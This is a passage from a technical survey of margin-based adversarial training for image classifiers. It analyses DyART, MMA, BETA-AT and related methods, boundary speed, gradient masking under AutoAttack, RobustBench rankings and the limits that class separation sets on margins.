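The denominator is positive, so the sign of the speed depends only on the numerator. The boundary moves away from x exactly when training raises the logit margin φ at x̂. A change in φ at x itself has no direct effect. A larger gradient norm in the denominator makes the boundary move less. Raising φ by 0.1 at x̂ moves the boundary by 0.01 if the gradient norm there is 10, and by 0.002 if it is 50.

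We can check this with the one-dimensional example from the discussion of MMA, where φ(t) = (1 − 0.6θ) − (2 − θ)t, t is now a position on the line, and the input is at 0. At θ = 0 the boundary is at 0.5 and the slope is −2. Raising θ by one unit changes φ at the boundary point by −0.1, and dividing by the slope's magnitude gives a speed of −0.1/2 = −0.05. Differentiating R = (1 − 0.6θ)/(2 − θ) at θ = 0 gives the same value.

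### Conflicting dynamics

All images share the same parameters, so a step of gradient descent combines the updates that would help each image in the batch. The speed relative to one image is a sum of contributions from every image in the batch, some of which can be negative.

In the simplest conflict, two training examples from different classes lie on a line at 0 and 10, with the boundary at 3, so their margins are 3 and 7. Moving the boundary to the right increases the first margin and reduces the second by the same amount, so no step can increase both.

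Under adversarial training, even an image's own contribution can be negative, as in the example with θ when ε = 1.

Xu and colleagues measured the speeds during one step of adversarial training on two pretrained networks. Among inputs with margins under 8/255, the margin shrank for 28.8 per cent on one network and 29.4 per cent on the other. The boundary moves away from some vulnerable inputs while moving closer to others, a pattern they call conflicting dynamics.

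*Everyone Matters* reports the same conflict, calling the input margin the "robust radius". Its method, Dyna-CAT, also moves the boundary away faster from inputs with smaller radii. The paper argues that this distributes robustness more fairly among individual images and so improves overall robustness when a network's capacity is limited.

The finding shows that adversarial training does not increase every small margin at every step, but it is weaker evidence of a defect than it may seem. About 71 per cent of the small margins did grow. A margin that shrinks in one step may grow in the next, when the batch contains different images, so the figures do not show how many margins shrink over a whole training run. Some shrinking is also necessary where margins conflict, as in the example on the line, where balancing the two margins means reducing the larger one.

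### The exact margin gradient

The speed formula holds for any direction of parameter change, so it also gives the margin gradient:

∇_θ R(x) = ∇_θ φ(x̂) / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖_q

The factor μ in MMA's version is therefore 1/‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖_q. Ding and colleagues treat it as a constant and leave it out of the training step, while DyART computes it for each image. Ding and colleagues' formula also requires a differentiable norm, whereas Xu and colleagues' theorem covers the ℓ∞ norm.

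Leaving out the factor changes how training resolves a conflict between two images. Suppose a step has the following effects:

| Image | Gradient norm at x̂ | Change in φ at x̂ | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | +0.10 | +0.51/255 |
| B | 10 | −0.08 | −2.04/255 |

MMA weights the two changes in φ equally, so it counts the step as an improvement of 0.02. But the margins fall by 1.53/255 in total, and a method that uses the exact gradient with equal weights would move in the opposite direction.

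The exact margin gradient needs no second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues held the gradient norm G = ‖∇_x φ‖_q constant when differentiating φ/G. This discarded the term −φ ∇_θ G/G², and the resulting approximation rewards larger logits when used at the image. At the closest boundary point x̂, φ is zero, so the discarded term vanishes. DyART can therefore find x̂, compute φ/G there, and treat both x̂ and G as constants during backpropagation without introducing an error.

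The gradient is exact only if the search returns the correct boundary point. Otherwise, DyART computes the gradient of the distance to the wrong part of the boundary. Brooks (2025), in *Margin-based regularization for deep neural networks*, nevertheless credits the margin gradient with substantially improving robustness.

### A cost that favours small margins

DyART uses a cost function h(R) to combine the margins R of many images into one loss. A training step pushes each margin outwards with strength −h′(R), the rate at which the cost falls as the margin grows. Xu and colleagues require h to be decreasing and convex. A decreasing h keeps the push outwards, and strict convexity makes it stronger for smaller margins.

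For the examples at 0 and 10, the two margins always add up to 10. A loss that falls linearly with the margin gives the same total wherever the boundary lies, so it does not favour the closer example. With a strictly convex loss, the total is lowest when both margins are 5, so a boundary that starts at 3 moves away from the nearer example until the two pushes balance.

DyART uses an exponential cost with a cut-off:

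h(R) = (1/α) exp(−αR) if R < γ, and 0 otherwise

When an image's margin R is below the threshold γ, DyART pushes the decision boundary away from it with strength exp(−αR), where α controls how quickly the push weakens with distance. GAIRAT and MAIL also concentrate on vulnerable images, but they estimate vulnerability from attack steps or probabilities, while DyART uses the distance itself.

A small formal drawback of the cut-off is that h is not convex over its whole range, because the cost jumps down to zero at γ. Subtracting exp(−αγ)/α from the cost below γ would remove the jump without changing the training gradients.

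### How much the chosen constants favour small margins

Xu and colleagues use α = 3 and γ = 16/255. If R is measured on the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as γ, the exponential hardly varies below the cut-off. The table compares the push at α = 3 with the push at α = 37.

| Margin R | Push with α = 3 | Push with α = 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4/255 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 8/255 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 12/255 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
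| just below 16/255 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

With α = 3, an image on the boundary gets a push only about 1.2 times as strong as one whose margin is just below the cut-off. A tenfold difference would require an α of about 37.

So the cost function is close to the hinge max(0, γ − R), which pushes up every margin below γ equally. Once the jump is removed, the exponential cost approaches this hinge as α approaches zero. The earlier objection to the hinge was that a 2/255 drop in one image's margin can be offset by an equal gain for an image farther from the decision boundary. Under DyART, the gain has to be only slightly larger than the drop. If one margin falls from 9/255 to 7/255, a rise in another from 12/255 to about 14.12/255 offsets it.

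The factor 1/‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖_q does not make up for this. It gives more weight to images for which a given change in φ moves the boundary farther, and these images need not have small margins. It can even favour larger margins. Suppose two images have φ = 2 and margins of 4/255 and 12/255, and φ falls at a constant rate between each image and its boundary. The gradient norms are then 127.5 and 42.5, so the factor is three times as large for the farther image. Multiplying by the exponential push still leaves the farther image with about 2.7 times as much weight on its logit gradient. The nearer image would get more weight only if α exceeded 35.

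The factor is still correct, because the same rise in φ gains three times as much distance for the farther image. Its purpose is to convert logits into distance. (The gradients ∇_θ φ also differ between images, so the weights alone do not determine the final influence.)

With these constants, the exponential has little effect among images with margins below 16/255, so most of the prioritising must come from the cut-off that separates them from all the others. On the line with examples at 0 and 10, a plain hinge with γ = 6 also moves the boundary from 3, because only the nearer example's margin is below the threshold. The boundary stops at 4, where the farther example's margin has fallen to 6. Beyond that point, both examples would push equally hard in opposite directions.

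A more general reason why DyART may protect small margins is that it trains at each image's own closest boundary point, x̂. The image's contribution to the parameter step then points along ∇_θ φ(x̂), so a small enough contribution raises φ at x̂. Only the other images and the cross-entropy term can reduce that image's margin. Adversarial training does not guarantee this, as the example with θ shows. MMA has the same advantage, so this reason cannot explain a difference between MMA and DyART.

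### A search that does not compare every class

DyART finds x̂ with FAB, which normally linearises the gap to every wrong class at each iteration. This requires the gradient of every logit, and so one backward pass per class at each iteration, or ten on CIFAR-10 and 200 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by searching for the soft decision boundary, where the soft logit margin Φ is zero. Φ combines all the wrong logits into one number, so the search needs only one input gradient:

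∇_x Φ = ∇_x z_y − Σ_{j≠y} w_j ∇_x z_j, with w_j = exp(βz_j) / Σ_{k≠y} exp(βz_k)

Backpropagation computes this weighted sum in a single pass, regardless of the number of classes. The margin gradient formula still holds with Φ in place of φ.

The search can still miss a nearby boundary because the weights w_j depend on the logits but not on how fast each gap changes. In the earlier example, one wrong class trails the true class by 1 with a gradient norm of 1, while another trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 4. The second class's boundary is closer, but at DyART's β = 5 its weight is only about 0.7 per cent, so the first step moves almost entirely towards the first class. Later iterations recompute the weights and may correct this, or they may settle on a boundary point that is only locally the closest.

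Even with the soft boundary, FAB needs several iterations per batch. Brooks and colleagues found DyART so computationally demanding that they ran it for only three epochs per candidate when searching for training settings.

### The full hybrid loss

DyART adds the margin cost to ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered images. In Brooks and colleagues' notation, for a batch of N images of which m are correctly classified, the loss is

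L = (1/N) Σ CE(x_i, y_i) + (λ/m) Σ h(R(x_i))

The first sum runs over the whole batch and the second over the correctly classified images. Each training step after burn-in works as follows.

1. Classify the batch and compute cross-entropy on every image.
2. For each correctly classified image, use FAB to find the closest point x̂ on the soft boundary and its distance R.
3. Give the image a weight of exp(−αR) if R is below γ, and zero otherwise.
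4. Compute the margin gradient at x̂ and multiply it by this weight.
5. Average these gradients, multiply by λ, and move the parameters in the direction that raises the margins and lowers cross-entropy.

The weight λ is 1,000, which is less extreme than it looks because distances on the pixel scale are small. As long as an image's margin stays below γ, increasing it by 1/255 lowers the weighted margin loss by at most 3.9. But that is still large compared with the cross-entropy of an undecided two-class example, which is 0.69.

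The margin term can influence the logits much more strongly than cross-entropy does. For an image with φ = 2 and R = 10/255, the gradient norm is 51 if φ falls at a constant rate towards the boundary. The margin term then pushes φ upwards at x̂ with a strength of 1,000 × 0.889/51, or about 17, while cross-entropy does so at the image itself with a strength of 0.12. These figures leave out the averaging over the batch, which is nearly the same for both terms when most images are correctly classified.

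This balance changes abruptly when an image crosses the boundary. The margin term strongly pushes the boundary away from a correctly classified image, but no longer includes the image once it is misclassified. Only cross-entropy can then bring it back to the correct side, with a strength of about 0.5 near the boundary in the two-class case. A step that moves the boundary past one image to increase the margins of others can therefore be hard to reverse, which may reduce the network's clean accuracy.

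Burn-in matters for the same reason. Without it, a few images classified correctly by chance could dominate the training step while the network still needs to learn the classes. At the start of training, only about 13 images in a batch of 128 are correct, so averaging over m would give each a weight of 1,000/13, or about 77. Once 115 images are correct, the weight is about 8.7.

### Results for boundary speed and robust accuracy

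Xu and colleagues checked whether DyART reduces the conflict that motivated it. The share of shrinking margins was 29.2 per cent under adversarial training and 15.3 per cent under DyART. The drop is large, but some improvement was expected because DyART's training step follows the gradient of the same quantity that the test measures. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the exponential cost, and the constants suggest that this cost contributed little.

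The main comparison of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 uses WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Difference from DyART |
|---|---|---|
| DyART | 54.69% | – |
| TRADES | 54.28% | −0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 53.20% | −1.49 |
| MMA | 44.02% | −10.67 |

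DyART's lead over TRADES is 41 of the 10,000 test images. If the two networks disagreed on 1,000 images and each disagreement were decided by a coin toss, their scores would typically differ by about 32 images. A lead of 41 images is therefore weak evidence that DyART is better.

DyART's lead over adversarial training is 149 images, too many for this kind of chance alone to explain. However, retraining with another random seed also changes the result. Ding and colleagues' two MMA runs differed by 1.23 points, nearly as much as DyART's 1.49-point lead. A convincing comparison would need several runs of each method, with an average difference clearly larger than the variation between runs.

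Only the lead over MMA is so large that such variation probably does not explain it. MMA also falls 9.2 points behind adversarial training here, although the two were about equal in Ding and colleagues' own tests. MMA scores 2 to 3 points lower under AutoAttack than in its two original runs, which fits the earlier signs that the original attacks had missed some adversarial inputs. Most of the new gap comes from adversarial training, which scored 46.47 per cent in the original comparison and 53.20 per cent in this one. Its score rose despite the stronger test, so the training set-up evidently made a large difference.

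DyART leads MMA by 10.67 points, but part of that lead could come from any of several differences besides the exact margin gradient. DyART also searches with FAB instead of PGD and bisection, uses a closer soft boundary, has a different cost function and threshold, and gives the margin term much more weight.

At budgets larger than 8/255, TRADES has the highest robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues summarise their results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet as improved robustness under various perturbation sizes, but the improvement does not extend to every size. This may be partly because they tuned each method for 8/255. A method can also gain robust accuracy at one budget by increasing margins that are just below it, without producing many margins large enough to withstand a stronger attacker.

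DyART retains substantial accuracy under the full AutoAttack ensemble, unlike GAIRAT, whose apparent advantage under PGD disappeared. Brooks and colleagues later obtained 33.24 per cent with the same α, γ and λ on the smaller VGG-16 network. They did not use the weight averaging or generated images with which Xu and colleagues improved their results (see "Which design choices survive strong attacks").

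## Which design choices survive strong attacks

DyART differs from the large margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues in several ways at once, so its robust accuracy alone doesn't show which of them matter. To find out, Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simpler loss in stages and attacked the resulting networks. Most of the gains they measured under APGD-CE disappear under AutoAttack.

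### Adding DyART's parts in stages

Brooks and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, a smaller network than those in the original papers, to stay within their computing budget. They trained on 45,000 images for 200 epochs and held back 5,000 for validation. From each run they kept the version of the network that did best on 1,024 validation images altered by a 20-step PGD attack.

The baseline uses the linearised margin at the input, a hinge penalty, λ = 25 and only the strongest wrong class. Each addition was tried at several learning rates, and two networks were reported, one with the highest clean accuracy and one with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE. The table shows the networks with the highest APGD-CE accuracy, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

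| Training loss | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| – with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| – with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| – with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| – with FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| – with FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
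| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The exponential cost with λ = 1,000 fails under the full AutoAttack, although it is the best method under APGD-CE alone, almost 16 points ahead of DyART. AutoAttack's three other attacks broke 99.7 per cent of the images that had survived APGD-CE, leaving only 13 of the 10,000 test images. DyART lost only 28 images to the same three attacks.

Clean accuracy was already a sign that the APGD-CE result might be unreliable. With the same exponential cost and λ = 1,000, the network chosen for clean accuracy reached 87.51 per cent, only 1.7 points below plain cross-entropy, and still scored 47.38 per cent under APGD-CE. DyART lost 16.4 points of clean accuracy and had a lower APGD-CE score, but that score held up under AutoAttack.

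Gradient masking would explain the collapse from 49 per cent to almost zero. The frozen denominator in the linearised margin is a likely cause, because it rewards larger logits, and raising λ from 25 to 1,000 makes that reward more than 30 times as strong. Brooks and colleagues report neither the size of the logits nor the results of AutoAttack's individual attacks, so this remains a hypothesis. Dividing the logits by a constant before running APGD-CE would be a simple test.

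The selection procedure may have made the problem worse. Choosing learning rates by APGD-CE accuracy and stopping points by PGD accuracy favours networks that resist gradient attacks on cross-entropy for any reason, including gradient masking.

### Testing the four conclusions

Brooks and colleagues conclude from these results that burn-in helps, that penalising small margins more heavily helps a lot, that a more accurate distance does not necessarily help, and that an accurate margin gradient greatly improves robustness.

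The evidence for burn-in is that adding it raised accuracy under APGD-CE from 14.29 to 27.64 per cent. Among the networks chosen for clean accuracy, adding it made almost no difference (13.17 per cent before, 13.30 after). AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all four networks to zero. Every DyART network in the study had a burn-in, so there is no test of what burn-in contributes to a network that withstands AutoAttack. The earlier argument for burn-in still holds where the margin term skips misclassified images.

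**Exponential cost.** With λ held at 25, replacing the hinge with the exponential cost lowered APGD-CE accuracy from 27.64 to 26.78 per cent. Accuracy rose to 49.26 per cent only when λ was raised to 1,000. Brooks and colleagues had tuned the hinge over λ = 10, 15, 20 and 25 and found 25 best, so the hinge might have done better with a larger λ.

An experiment using a hinge with λ of about 900 is missing. On correctly classified images, the exponential cost with α = 3 and λ = 1,000 is close to such a hinge. If the hinge also reached about 49 per cent, the weight would explain the gain, rather than the shape of the cost. The benefit under AutoAttack is 13 images in either case.

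**Accurate distances.** The networks with FAB distances seem to have used neither burn-in nor the exponential cost. If so, the right baseline is the original margin loss, which has 14.29 per cent accuracy under APGD-CE. Against that baseline, FAB alone lowers accuracy by 9 points, while FAB with the soft boundary raises it by 11.

Brooks and colleagues also don't explain how they compute the gradient of a distance found by search. The hinge uses R only to decide whether an image is below γ, while the direction of the training step depends on the gradient, so a better distance with a poor gradient may achieve little. DyART relies on FAB because DyART's margin gradient is correct only at the closest boundary point. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that DyART could do without an accurate search.

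No experiment adds the exact margin gradient by itself. DyART combines it with burn-in, the exponential cost, λ = 1,000, FAB and the soft boundary, and no other network has all of these without the exact gradient. Brooks and colleagues infer the gradient's importance from the 33-point difference that remains. This is reasonable, since the difference is large and no other addition produced meaningful accuracy under AutoAttack, but the parts may work only in combination.

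The exact gradient also changes the linearised loss in two ways. It moves the training step from the image to the closest boundary point, and it divides by the slope of φ there. MMA makes only the first change and still keeps substantial accuracy under AutoAttack. The 2020 leaderboard of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists MMA at 41.44 per cent for ℓ∞, with WideResNet-28-4 and no extra data. This is 5.7 points less than Ding and colleagues measured for a network with the same clean accuracy. For ℓ2 at a budget of 0.5, MMA has 66.09 per cent, close to the 67.68 per cent of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. There is therefore better evidence for training at the boundary point than for dividing by the slope.

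Neither change guarantees robustness. The DyART network chosen for clean accuracy scored 84.89 per cent on clean data and 18.77 per cent under APGD-CE, but only 0.01 per cent under AutoAttack. It used the same loss, margin gradient and λ as the network that scored 33.24 per cent under AutoAttack. The sweep that produced the two networks varied the learning rate and batch size, so these settings can apparently matter as much as any part of the loss.

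The study covers one small architecture, one dataset and one budget, and reports no repeated runs. It also doesn't include an adversarially trained VGG-16 for comparison, so it is unclear whether 33.24 per cent is a good result for this network.

### How maximising cross-entropy can miss an adversarial input

When gradients are masked, an attack fails to find the highest cross-entropy within the budget. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attack can fail even when it finds that maximum.

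With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on φ, so the input with the highest loss also has the smallest logit gap. With more classes, cross-entropy also rises when probability spreads over many wrong classes without any of them overtaking the true one.

Suppose an attack on a ten-class network can reach two inputs. At the first, the true class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09, and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is 2.21. At the second, the true class has 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy returns the first input, even though only the second is adversarial.

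Le, Dao and colleagues show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that, with K classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost log K, and a wrong one can have one as low as log 2. With ten classes, a prediction with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore be right or wrong. With 1,000 classes, the range extends to 6.91.

Robey and colleagues also give an example with a linear classifier, in work that forms a chapter of Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). The input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the three logits are

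z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

The first class is the true one, the input is (0, −1), and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The table compares the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy with one that minimises the logit gap.

| Perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.551 | Class 1, correct |
| (0, 0.8), highest cross-entropy | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.970 | Class 1, correct |
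| (0.566, 0.566), smallest logit gap | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.920 | Class 3, wrong |

Raising x₂ lowers the true logit, which brings both wrong classes closer to it. Raising x₁ brings the third class closer but moves the second away by the same amount. Cross-entropy counts both wrong classes, so maximising it means spending the whole budget on x₂. But the prediction changes only if one wrong class overtakes the true class, and moving diagonally in x₁ and x₂ is better for that.

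The formula for linear classifiers gives an input margin of 1/√2, or about 0.707, so adversarial inputs exist within the budget. Changing x₂ alone reaches the boundary only at distance 1, so the attack on cross-entropy fails for every budget between 0.707 and 1, even with a perfect search.

Multiplying all the logits by ten moves the point of highest cross-entropy almost onto the diagonal, where the attack succeeds. Hitaj and colleagues used the same multiplication to expose GAIRAT's weakness. The maximum of cross-entropy can be in the wrong place for an attack if the logits are close together, and its gradient vanishes if they are very far apart.

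The difference between two logits avoids both problems. Its gradient does not contain the probability of the wrong class, so it does not vanish when the logits are large. In the earlier linear example with logits multiplied by 1,000, PGD on the logit difference would still move every pixel in the right direction.

### Separate objectives for attack and training

Ordinary adversarial training uses cross-entropy for both the attack and the training step. Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy suits only the training step. Divided by log 2, it is never negative and is at least 1 on every misclassified input, so its average is an upper bound on the error rate. Training that lowers this bound limits the error rate, but an attack can raise the bound without causing any errors.

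The attack uses the difference z_j − z_y between a wrong class's logit and the correct class's logit. If the largest difference over all wrong classes and permitted perturbations is positive, the perturbation that achieves it is adversarial. Otherwise, no permitted perturbation gives a wrong class a higher logit than the correct class. This holds for any network, but only for the true maximum, which a gradient search in a deep network may not reach.

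Their training method, BETA-AT, applies this to each image as follows.

1. Start a separate perturbation for every wrong class.
2. For each wrong class j, take gradient steps that raise z_j − z_y, and project the perturbation back into the budget after each step.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest final difference. This completes the attack, which they call BETA, for Best Targeted Attack.
4. Take a training step that lowers cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

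On CIFAR-10, BETA-AT runs nine searches per image instead of one, so it needs far more computation than PGD training with the same number of steps.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with the fast gradient sign method, two versions of PGD, APGD and BETA. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under any one of these five attacks, both for the version that did best on validation data and for the version at the end of training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently.

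| Training method | Attack steps | Clean, best version | Robust, best version | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART | 10 | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA-AT | 10 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT | 20 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps, BETA-AT's best version is only 0.7 points ahead of adversarial training and half a point behind MART, though its clean accuracy is higher than either's. The difference from adversarial training is clearer at the end of training, when adversarial training has dropped 4.2 points from its peak, a decline known as robust overfitting, and BETA-AT has dropped 0.2.

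Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the use of cross-entropy in the attack. Their experiment supports this only in part, because BETA-AT changes both the attack's objective and the number of searches. Running nine cross-entropy searches, each aimed at a different wrong class, would separate the two effects. Stopping training at the best version of the network also avoids most of the drop in robust accuracy, with far less computation. Robey and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the networks in this comparison, so the true robust accuracies may be lower than reported.

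### What the attack objective changes in measurement

The choice of objective has clearer benefits for testing networks than for training them. Robey and colleagues ran BETA with 30 steps on nine highly robust CIFAR-10 networks. Its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast. Targeted APGD, which also uses logit gaps, did at least as well on all nine networks with the same number of steps.

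Le and colleagues include cross-entropy in their comparison. They attacked one ResNet-18 per dataset, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The minimum-margin attack in the table searches for a small logit gap.

| Dataset | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Minimum-margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.39% | 57.61% | 56.01% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.55% | 28.85% | 27.90% | 27.68% |
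| ImageNet | 29.36% | 27.34% | 25.66% | 25.26% |

APGD-CE overestimates robust accuracy by 3 to 6 points compared with AutoAttack. The minimum-margin attack stays within half a point of AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 it took 2 minutes rather than 104. The two APGD attacks use the same search method, so the difference between their scores mainly reflects the loss. That difference is smallest on CIFAR-10, which has the fewest classes. This fits the argument about probability spreading over many wrong classes, but three networks are too few to establish a trend.

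If differences of a few points like these are typical for robustly trained networks, a misplaced maximum of cross-entropy is unlikely to explain the component study's fall from 49.26 to 0.13 per cent, and masking is the more plausible cause. DyART's difference of 0.28 points is unusually small.

A margin objective is good at finding adversarial inputs for one network, but its average value is a poor way to compare networks. Suppose the attack leaves network A with a logit gap of −0.01 on 99 images and a gap of 100 on the remaining image, while network B has a gap of 0.5 on all 100 images. A has the higher average gap, 0.99 against 0.5, even though it is robust on only one image and B is robust on all 100.

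Le and colleagues prove that ranking networks by their average worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss takes one fixed value on correct predictions and a higher one on errors, apart from a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy, the logit gap and the DLR loss fail this condition. For each of them, at any positive budget, there are data on which a classifier with almost no robust accuracy has a lower worst-case loss than a perfectly robust one. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and classification error rank in opposite orders under their attacks. A low adversarial loss therefore doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, which has to be measured directly.

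### Margin methods on RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. It excludes networks whose input gradients are mostly zero, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. It lists a DyART network 18th among the downloadable models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The entries above it date from 2020 to 2024, so later work may have surpassed the scores below.

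The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Two more come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), and one of these uses DyART's architecture.

| Training method | Architecture | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 million | 93.69% | 63.89% |
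| Adversarial training, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | not listed | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | not listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The figure of 10 million images comes from Brooks and colleagues. Nicholas Carlini quotes an older copy of the leaderboard that gives 50 million for the larger 2023 network.

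The leading network matches DyART's clean accuracy and has 9.8 points more robust accuracy, but it has nearly ten times as many parameters as DyART's network. The number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the depth (the first number in the architecture's name) and to the square of the width (the second). The 2023 network, which has the same architecture as DyART's, has 3.4 points more robust accuracy and 1.3 points less clean accuracy. Different amounts of training data could explain these differences, so this comparison doesn't show which loss is better.

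Data and training technique matter more than the small differences between losses. DyART led TRADES by 0.41 points, while generated images and weight averaging together added 9.2 points to DyART's robust accuracy.

GAIRAT's network on the list has 59.64 per cent robust accuracy, far above the 38 to 40 per cent in the comparisons described earlier. Extra data seems a more likely explanation for this higher score than GAIRAT's weighting of images, because a network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), with the same architecture and extra unlabelled photographs, has 59.53 per cent.

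### The evidence for each design choice

Unless the table states otherwise, percentages are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Design choice | Reason given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on small logit gaps (MaCS) | Needs no search for the boundary | No adversarial test; a wider gap can accompany a smaller distance |
| More weight on images that seem vulnerable (GAIRAT) | Networks cannot fit every adversarial example | Beats adversarial training under PGD, loses to it by 8 to 15 points under AutoAttack |
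| Fixed or penalised Lipschitz constant | Turns the logit gap into a guaranteed distance | Proven guarantees, mostly at small budgets and with lower clean accuracy |
| Linearised distance with a frozen denominator | Avoids second derivatives | 14.29% under APGD-CE, 0% under AutoAttack |
| Burn-in | R is useful only on correctly classified images | Gain under APGD-CE in one of two comparisons; 0% under AutoAttack with and without it |
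| Exponential cost | Protects small margins first | No gain at equal λ; 0.13% under AutoAttack at λ = 1,000 |
| FAB distances | More accurate than linearisation | 0% under AutoAttack with the simpler loss; DyART needs the boundary point |
| Soft boundary | One input gradient instead of one per class | Saves computation; no separate test in a network that withstands AutoAttack |
| Training at the closest boundary point | Moves the boundary where it is nearest | MMA keeps 41% to 44% under AutoAttack, DyART 33% on VGG-16 and 55% on a larger network |
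| Division by the slope at that point | Converts a change in logits into a change in distance | Sound derivation; no experiment isolates it |
| Logit gap as the attack's objective | Cross-entropy can peak at a correctly classified input | Close to AutoAttack in testing; small gains in training, with less robust overfitting |
| Generated images and weight averaging | Improve robustness on new images | Raise DyART from 54.69% to 63.89% under AutoAttack |

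## How large a margin to ask for

Every loss with a margin threshold needs a value for that threshold, γ. For an attacker with a budget of 8/255, DyART uses 16/255 and MMA uses 32/255. A larger margin protects against a stronger attacker, but it can leave less room for the margins around other images, and far enough from an image the correct label changes.

### The distance between classes

Suppose a network correctly classifies two inputs of different classes that lie a distance D apart. Their input margins R₁ and R₂ cannot add up to more than D. The network predicts the first class everywhere closer than R₁ to the first input, and the second class everywhere closer than R₂ to the second. If R₁ + R₂ exceeded D, these regions would overlap, and the network would have to predict both classes for any input in the overlap. With D = 20/255, the margins could be 10/255 each, or 4/255 and 16/255,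 but not 12/255 each.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured D in four datasets. For each training image, they found the differently labelled training image closest to it in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset, with half that distance in the last column. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

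| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 94/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 27/255 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 12/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 23/255 |

If D is the smallest distance between two training images of different classes, then D/2 is the largest margin that all the training images can have at the same time. A classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest training image achieves this margin, because a point within D/2 of one image cannot be closer to an image of another class.

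On CIFAR-10, a margin of 8/255 for every image is therefore well within reach, and so is DyART's threshold of 16/255. MMA's threshold of 32/255 is not, because the closest pair of images is only 54/255 apart. On SVHN, even 16/255 is too much for the closest pair. (The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. For two identical images with different labels, D is zero and no classifier can get both right.)

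Test images are also well separated from the training images of other classes. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance is 0.220, or 56/255.

### When the true class changes

The dataset contains only some of the possible images, so a perturbation can change an image's true class long before it reaches the nearest image of another class in the dataset. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the smallest perturbation that changes the class a person would assign. If the margin R is larger than the length of this perturbation, the network wrongly gives the old label to an image that now belongs to another class.

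They tested this on MNIST by altering digits within an ℓ∞ budget and showing the results to 40 people. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label. An algorithm produced some of the alterations, using the closest digit of another class after small rotations and shifts. One of the researchers made the others by hand in an image editor.

| Budget | Success rate, algorithm | Success rate, by hand |
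|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A budget of 0.3 is below the limit of 0.368 set by the distance between training images, but people already saw a different digit in at least a fifth of the cases.

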